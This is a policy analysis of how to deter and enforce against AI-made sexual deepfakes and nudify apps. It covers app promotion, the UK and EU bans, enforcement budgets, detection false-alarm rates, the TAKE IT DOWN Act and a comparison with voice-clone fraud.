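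In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly got round its advertising checks and, according to Indicator, had placed thousands of adverts for nudify apps. Other advertisers continued. Indicator counted 4,215 adverts for 15 services after 11 June, and then at least 9,156 for 11 tools after 10 September. These totals depend on how hard the journalists looked, so they don't show that advertising doubled, but they do show that the lawsuit didn't stop it. Indicator found that most of the adverts promoted smaller services with tens of thousands of visits a month, so blocking the adverts would mainly make it harder for new services to find customers.

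### An app that stopped rewarding its promoters

Nudify services also recruit users to advertise for them. Someone who posts a referral link on Reddit can earn free credits when another person buys some. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 commercial nudify apps, and two thirds contained a referral link. The links came from 1,021 users, who posted them an average of only 2.4 times each, so police could hardly pursue them all.

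One app dominated these mentions until October 2025, when its owner changed the terms of service so that it could end rewards and cancel credits at any time. Promotion dropped sharply, and most later mentions came from users complaining that their credits had gone.

This is one app, and the data end on 21 November, so the drop may have had other causes or may not have lasted. The owner was probably protecting its income rather than potential victims. Still, the timing suggests that much of the promotion depended on a small reward that one company controlled. Some users moved to other apps, which was easy because 27% of promoters already advertised more than one. Medeiros and colleagues measured promotion, not use, so nobody knows whether fewer people made images.

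### Casual users and technical ones

The data show that Reddit and 4chan users would respond differently to restrictions. On Reddit, people mostly discussed commercial apps. On 4chan, three quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people generate images independently, and 30% of reactions to links for commercial products were negative. The specialised model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. After adjusting for the larger number of 4chan posts, mentions of the model were about 16 times as common on 4chan.

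Closing commercial apps would therefore affect Reddit's users much more. They would also struggle to find someone to make images for them. Of 17,702 requests for images on 4chan, only 62 got a reply with an image or a resource. The automated method probably missed some, but even ten times as many would be under 4% of requests.

A few casual users do learn to generate images themselves. Among 172 named 4chan users who posted generated images, 71 had started out in another role, and 40 of those had first been in contact with people who shared instructions and resources. Nobody has measured how many users would learn this way because an app closed. A man who has spent months in a forum may well do so, but it seems unlikely for a boy who wanted to make his friends laugh that afternoon.

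### Why suppliers may be easier to deter

The threat of punishment should also deter people who sell the tools more than people who use them. By the earlier estimate, about 400,000 American teenagers have made a sexual deepfake, whereas the audit of nudify websites covered 85 sites, few enough for investigators to watch. Most of the operators are presumably adults, although teenagers ran some of the booter services discussed earlier. Operators also decide each month whether to stay in business, so they have more time to consider the law than a boy in a group chat does.

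The penalty needed to deter someone is also easier to calculate for an operator seeking profit than for a boy trying to impress his friends. If a service earns $1 million in profit and its owner sees a 10% chance of a fine, a fine of more than $10 million removes the financial reason to continue. An operator also loses income whenever an app store, host or payment firm drops him, even if no court convicts him. Regulators can take action against these companies because they have offices, assets and reputations.

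Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. One of the five, in Tennessee, makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess a tool designed for making such material. Another, in Arkansas, lets the attorney general sue a developer whose tool someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law covers dedicated nudify apps, while Arkansas's could also cover a general chatbot.

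### The British and European bans

Sources give different start dates for the British and EU bans, partly because some confuse separate offences and others use an older timetable.

| Ban | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | 29 June 2026 | 3 years in prison |
| EU: marketing or using AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent, or CSAM | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |

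The British ban on supplying the tools is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* records that the separate offence of making an image took effect earlier, on 6 February 2026. A third offence, for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, was still marked as not yet in force in an August 2026 copy of the Crime and Policing Act.

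A supplier commits the British offence if a reasonable person would think the tool was for making fake intimate images. He has a defence if he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making them without consent. Directors who agreed to the offence are liable along with the company. An internet host that didn't know it was storing the tool is protected only if it removes it promptly once it does know, so the police can put pressure on a host by notifying it. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, so it is too early to expect many cases.

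The European Parliament approved an EU ban on AI nudification apps in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The date Medeiros and colleagues give for the EU, December 2027 at the earliest, is therefore out of date. The ban covers any AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers must also build in adequate safeguards before they market a system (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

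The maximum fine may be a weaker deterrent than it looks. The original AI Act of 2024 capped fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two limits. If that rule also covers the new ban, a service with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

### Suppliers abroad and models at home

On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still open in Germany and Italy. The ten had received a combined 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six returned a nude image for free. The sites asked users to confirm they had consent, but a dishonest user could do so with one click.

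One day is far too short to judge the ban, but the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A supplier inside the EU has something to lose, while one outside can ignore the fine unless someone can collect it. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," and her party, Grüne (2026), pointed out that Austria hadn't even named an authority to enforce this one.

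San Francisco had the same difficulty. When Chiu spoke to Indicator, his office had served papers on eight defendants and was still trying to reach another. It expected to win by default against at least three, which normally means the defendant never answered. Collecting money from such a company is harder than winning the case. The British offence has the same gap, because it applies abroad only to UK nationals and UK organisations.

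Action by the companies that hidden suppliers depend on matters more than the threat of a fine. The sites that stayed open in December 2026 still used mainstream firms, including Cloudflare and Google. The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudify apps out of their app stores, search results and platforms. If those firms act, a site loses visitors even if nobody finds its owner. The site can return under a new name, as the booter services did within weeks of some police operations, but each time its owner spends money and loses customers.

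These measures don't affect a model that already runs on someone's own computer. It needs no host, payment or app store, and no authority can recall the copies. Openly available models also make it cheaper to start a new site, and at least two of the ten leading sites appeared to use one. But even 4chan's technical users did not work entirely on their own machines, since about 13% of their mentions of models were of Grok, which its owner can change at any time.

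## Where enforcement and detection money would do most

A legislature with a fixed budget can spend it on improving any of the four steps between an offence and its consequence: the victim learns of the image (a), someone reports it (r), investigators identify the offender (i), and a school, prosecutor or court acts (f). A longer maximum sentence only makes the last step harsher, without making any of the steps more likely.

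| Option | What it changes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer maximum sentences | Severity (s) | People hesitate to report a child, and prosecutors drop cases |
| More investigators and forensic staff | i, and f through better evidence | Graver crimes take up all the new staff's time |
| Faster platform answers to police | i | Companies hand over innocent users' data, or answer someone posing as an officer |
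| Easier reporting by victims and schools | r | Reports outnumber the people who can investigate them |
| Automated detection | a and r, and also i if the record names a user | False alarms swamp the reviewers, and strangers see lawful private pictures |

### What the money has bought so far

The cost of a longer maximum sentence comes later, in prison places, and stays small if courts convict few people.

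Recent American law came with little money for enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office's *Commerce and Consumer Regulatory Legislation* (2025) estimated that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would cost the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $4 million from 2025 to 2030. It gave the same figure for five other bills that the FTC would enforce, including one that requires "do not flush" labels on wet wipes, so the figure looks more like a standard allowance for a new duty than a measure of this problem. Congress still had to approve the money separately, and the estimate gives no figure for the investigators, prosecutors or prisons that the new crimes would need.

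Oregon is the best example of what investigators cost. It has one of 61 American task forces that follow up on tips from NCMEC. According to the Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Internet Crimes Against Children* (2025), tips to the state rose from 3,783 in 2020 to 10,372 in 2024, when the task force had five members. The legislature then paid $2.7 million for 14 more posts. Those posts cost $4.8 million in the next two-year budget, or about $170,000 per post per year.

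At the start of 2024, tips waited an average of 58 days before anyone read them. The wait fell to 31 days after one new analyst started in June, and to a day or less after a second started in November. Filling two of the 14 posts therefore seems to have cleared most of the backlog.

The effect on investigations is less clear. The task force and local police opened investigations in 23% of assigned cases in 2023 and 47% in 2024, and Oregon's justice department credits the new posts with most of the increase. But the share was already 42% from January to July 2024, before many of the new staff could have made a difference, and was 52% in the rest of the year. Some of the rise may also be better record-keeping, because the department hired people partly to keep better track of cases it had passed to local police. Arrests rose by over 50% in the second half of 2024. The department did not report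 convictions or whether fewer people offended.

Investigators rescued 19 children from ongoing abuse in the second half of the year, up from two in the first half. These rescues are a good reason to fund such teams, but they also mean that a case involving a fake nude of a classmate will often have to wait. A legislature that wants more deepfake cases investigated may have to pay for investigators who work only on those cases.

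Other task forces have less. Los Angeles received a federal grant of $1,042,765 for 2025, enough for about six posts at Oregon's prices, according to the Los Angeles Police Department's *Transmittal of the Application and Supplemental Grant Award* (2026). Mike Prado of the US Department of Homeland Security's cybercrime centre said in Our Rescue's *A Thousand-to-One* that his agency is very well resourced but local task forces are not. Congress renewed the task force programme in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Colleagues’ Bill to Combat Child Exploitation Signed into Law* (2025). The renewal permits spending but doesn't provide the money.

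Forensic laboratories have queues too. In 2022 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, and delays so bad in some areas that they failed victims (HMICFRS's *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*). In Arkansas, phones waited several months until the crime lab hired more staff and changed how they worked. By June 2026 the lab had assigned every phone case to an examiner, and none of those cases dated from before March, according to Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog*.

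Police can also waste money on procedure. Researchers who studied 35 forces in England and Wales found that a scoring system meant to prioritise urgent cases slowed examiners and officers down by giving them extra work, according to the University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*. The British government has since committed £140 million to police technology, including £115 million over three years for AI and automation, according to the trade association ADS. This is general police funding and doesn't come from the new laws on deepfakes.

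Nagin thinks better investigations probably don't raise the risk of capture much, which is a reason for caution about all this spending. But the three works he cites date from 1977 to 2011 and concern ordinary detective work, which often depends on a witness. An online offence may leave account and payment records, so tracing an anonymous poster is more like using the Danish DNA database, which did deter crime. Extra detectives would still achieve little where no company has kept the records.

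### Cheaper ways to get a name or a report

Companies bear most of the cost of answering police faster. South Korean police got answers to only 58% of their requests to foreign services. The tips that companies send without being asked are often poor too. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 10% of industry reports had too little information to show where the offence happened. For a dozen companies, including the AI firms xAI and Character Technologies, the share was over half.

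NCMEC adds that reports from xAI and Amazon's AI division improved significantly in early 2026. Public pressure may therefore help at almost no cost to taxpayers, although NCMEC doesn't explain why the companies improved. By comparison, CBO (2025) estimated that federal agencies would spend $18 million over five years processing platforms' yearly reports under a Senate bill on CSAM. The same sum would pay for about 21 investigators at Oregon's prices.

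Nobody has published the cost of getting more victims to report, but one cheap way might be to add a box to NCMEC's Take It Down form that sends the case to the police. The Take It Down service, which is separate from the Act of the same name, helps people remove sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18. It received over 130,000 requests in 2025, while only about 5,700 victims reported directly to the CyberTipline. If one in ten victims using the form ticked the box, direct reports from victims could more than triple.

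Many of those people live outside the United States, and some would not want the police involved, so one in ten may be too optimistic. The box would have to be optional, because a girl who thinks that asking for removal will start a criminal case against a classmate may not ask at all.

### An allocation example

All the numbers in this example are invented. People in one region commit 1,000 offences a year, and victims learn of 700. Victims report one in five of those, or 140. Police identify the offender in 80% of the cases they handle, and half of those offenders face a consequence. The region has $1 million to spend.

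| Use of the $1 million | Reports | Offenders identified | Offenders who face a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a longer maximum sentence | 140 | 112 | 56 |
| Better forensics: police identify 90% | 140 | 126 | 63 |
| Easier reporting: 40% of victims report | 280 | 224 | 112 |
| Same, but police can handle only 150 cases | 280 | 120 | 60 |
| Half on reporting (30% report), half on raising police capacity to 225 cases | 210 | 168 | 84 |

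Doubling the share of victims who report doubles the chance that an offender faces a consequence, from 5.6% to 11.2%. Better forensics raises it only to 6.3%, because police already identify most of the offenders whom victims report. Making reporting easier costs about $18,000 for each additional offender who faces a consequence, compared with $143,000 for better forensics.

This assumes that the police can keep up. If they can handle only 150 cases, almost half the reports wait, and the chance of a consequence rises only to 6%. Splitting the money raises it to 8.4%. A legislature should therefore find out how long reports already wait before it advertises a new hotline.

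The best choice also depends on the offender. The region in the example resembles a group of schools, where victims often know who did it. For the anonymous poster, the earlier estimates for reporting and identification are 20% each, so doubling either would double his chance of being caught, but nobody has measured which would cost less.

Some of the budget should also go on telling pupils how cases end, so that they notice the higher risk, or on warnings like those that turned some users away from illegal searches.

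### Three ways to detect an image

Software can detect copies of pictures that someone has already identified as abusive. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from each new upload and compares it with a list of hashes of known pictures. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing over 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, although more than 2,000 have registered to send it reports. Matching suits material that circulates for years, and 52% of the 29.4 million images companies reported in 2025 were repeats. But a fake nude that a boy has just made isn't on the list, so matching can only stop further copies after someone has reported the first.

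Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples to estimate whether a new picture is sexual, shows a child or came from an AI model. The classifier can't distinguish a deepfake that a woman never agreed to from one she made of herself, because consent isn't visible in the picture. Classifiers are therefore much more useful for CSAM, where consent is irrelevant, than for images of adults.

South Korean police have used a deepfake detection tool in 1,636 investigations, according to ThreatCluster. Such a tool can help prove that a video is fake, which may matter in court, but proving this doesn't show who made it.

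The third method is for the company that runs an image model to keep logs. These can link an uploaded photograph and the typed instructions to an account, a payment and a network address. This is the most promising method for deterrence because it works when the user makes the image, so it could identify even a boy who shows the image to nobody, whose risk of being caught is otherwise close to zero.

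Such records already lead to arrests. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases because X had reported them to NCMEC. Besides the 37,000 reports counted earlier, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists at least 145,000 about people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file without typing instructions. These mostly concern known abuse material, so they are weak evidence about pupils who use AI to undress a classmate.

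A government could make logging a condition of selling image generators, but operators of nudify apps outside its jurisdiction would ignore the rule, and authorities would get no logs from models that people run on their own computers.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform receives 10 million images, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It would then flag 950 abusive images and about 100,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

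This happens because abusive images are very rare on the platform. For half the alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one lawful picture in 10,500. Checking the alerts with a second classifier that had the same error rates would leave about 900 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, if the two made their mistakes independently. In practice, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging a picture of a child in a paddling pool.

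People would have to check the alerts. At one minute each, 101,000 alerts would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work, which a large company could afford. The bigger problem is the harm to people whose lawful pictures a stranger examines, and to anyone a tired reviewer wrongly reports to the police.

The same classifier is far more useful where abusive images are common. Suppose users complain about 10,000 pictures, including all 1,000 abusive ones. The classifier again finds 950 of those but wrongly flags only 90 of the 9,000 lawful pictures, so 91% of its alerts are correct. A platform can use it to sort complaints, or to check uploads to an image generator, with far fewer false alerts than if it scanned everything.

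### The privacy objection

Scanning examines everyone's pictures to find a few offenders, without any reason to suspect most of the people it affects. This objection is strongest for private messages, which many services encrypt so that only the sender and recipient can read them. A company could scan these messages only by weakening the encryption or running the scanner on people's phones. A later government could then extend the system to other forbidden material.

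Supporters of detection have good replies to privacy objections about matching, public posts and image generators. Matching reveals nothing about a picture unless it is on the list, and people expect less privacy for public posts. An image generator has to process the uploaded photograph anyway, so checking it there exposes nothing new to the company. These replies don't justify running a classifier on private chats, where nearly all the alerts would be about innocent people. Logs also create a risk, because a leak could expose the pictures that victims want gone. A company could reduce this risk by deleting photographs quickly and keeping only hashes and account details.

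In the United States, forcing companies to scan could raise the chance of finding an offender but lower the chance of convicting him. The Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If the government orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company acted as its agent and ask the court to exclude the evidence. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) that an FTC settlement with Pornhub's owner over its failure to block CSAM had put prosecutions at risk in this way.

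### Removing an image is not catching its maker

The TAKE IT DOWN Act limits harm by requiring platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a request. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must send the platform a signed written request that identifies the image and states that she didn't consent to it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Dupree, Hanlon and Laub (2026), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, note that the rule excludes email and internet access providers and protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. A platform that is unsure therefore has good reason to remove the image, even if the request is mistaken or malicious. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), it is unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies.

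The FTC (2026) began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore it. It also warned 12 nudify services for having no way to request removal. Each violation could cost a company up to $53,088. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act.

Faster removal would help victims. In 2025, before the rule applied, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after a notice from NCMEC. But in a school, most pupils who want to see an image will have seen it well within 48 hours. The person who posted it loses only the post, unless someone also reports him. He may get less out of sharing a picture if he expects it to disappear quickly, but this is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of being identified.

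Removing an image can even make the poster harder to identify if the platform also deletes the poster's records. A legislature could prevent this cheaply by requiring platforms to keep account details for a fixed period so that police can obtain them with a warrant.

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how a victim can report a platform that misses the deadline, but reporting it doesn't reveal who posted the image, and some people exploit victims' wish to find out. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company that had allegedly misled victims of sextortion (threats over sexual images) into believing it would identify the criminals. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

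### How far this applies to voice-clone fraud

In voice-clone fraud, a criminal uses AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim trusts and asks for money. The chance that the criminal faces a consequence is again the product of the chances of the same steps, so longer sentences do little if police rarely identify anyone. But the weak steps are different, because victims usually discover the fraud when they speak to the real person after the money has gone, whereas a woman may never learn of a deepfake in a closed forum.

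The offender is also different, because he wants money and may call hundreds of strangers, often from another country. He has no head teacher or classmates to fear, so the informal penalties that do much to deter a schoolboy hardly apply. But he has to receive a payment, which a bank can delay or trace. Money spent on stopping suspicious transfers can prevent the loss itself, while nothing comparable can undo the spread of an image.

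Fraud makes up 44% of recorded crime in England and Wales, according to Solicitor News' *Police System Faces Biggest Overhaul in 200 Years*. Police can't investigate every case, so governments have turned to the companies whose services scammers use to reach victims. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against advertising practices that may help impersonation scams, Newsroom America reported. A US bill would make dating services warn users who had contact with an account suspended for fraud. Pressure on such companies makes sense for deepfakes too, but the argument for spending on school reporting doesn't apply to fraud.

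### The data governments would need

A government has to count cases at each step to find the weakest one. The victim surveys proposed for South Korea would cover the first two steps. The other figures have to come from schools, police, companies and courts.

| Step or cost | Figure to collect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Incidents that schools learn of, and the share they pass to police | Schools |
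| Identification | Share of cases with a named suspect, separately for known and anonymous offenders | Police |
| Company records | Requests sent, answers received, days taken, and cases where no records existed | Police and platforms |
| Forensics | Days from seizing a device to a usable result | Laboratories |
| Detection | Share of alerts that reviewers confirm, and of confirmed alerts that lead to a suspect | Platforms, NCMEC |
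| Consequence | Outcome, offender's age, and days since the first report | Schools, prosecutors, courts |
| Cost | Spending per case at each step | All of them |

Besides the dates of the offence and the report, each record should show whether the image was a deepfake. Companies often leave this out. In their reports to NCMEC from 2023 to 2025, they marked about 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000.

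Police forces also have to use the same definitions. A witness told the UK Parliament that comparing digital forensics across the 43 forces in England and Wales had been "very tricky", because each does things slightly differently. If one force counts a phone as waiting from the day officers seize it and another from the day it reaches the laboratory, nobody can tell from their backlogs which one needs more money.

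Legislatures can demand such figures when they approve the budget. Oregon's legislature did, so anyone can check what its 14 posts achieved. The bill to renew the American task forces, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would have required an estimate of the resources that each task force and the FBI need. A state could also test whether spending deters anyone by adding investigators in randomly chosen counties a year before the others, then comparing what pupils in both groups of counties report in anonymous surveys.
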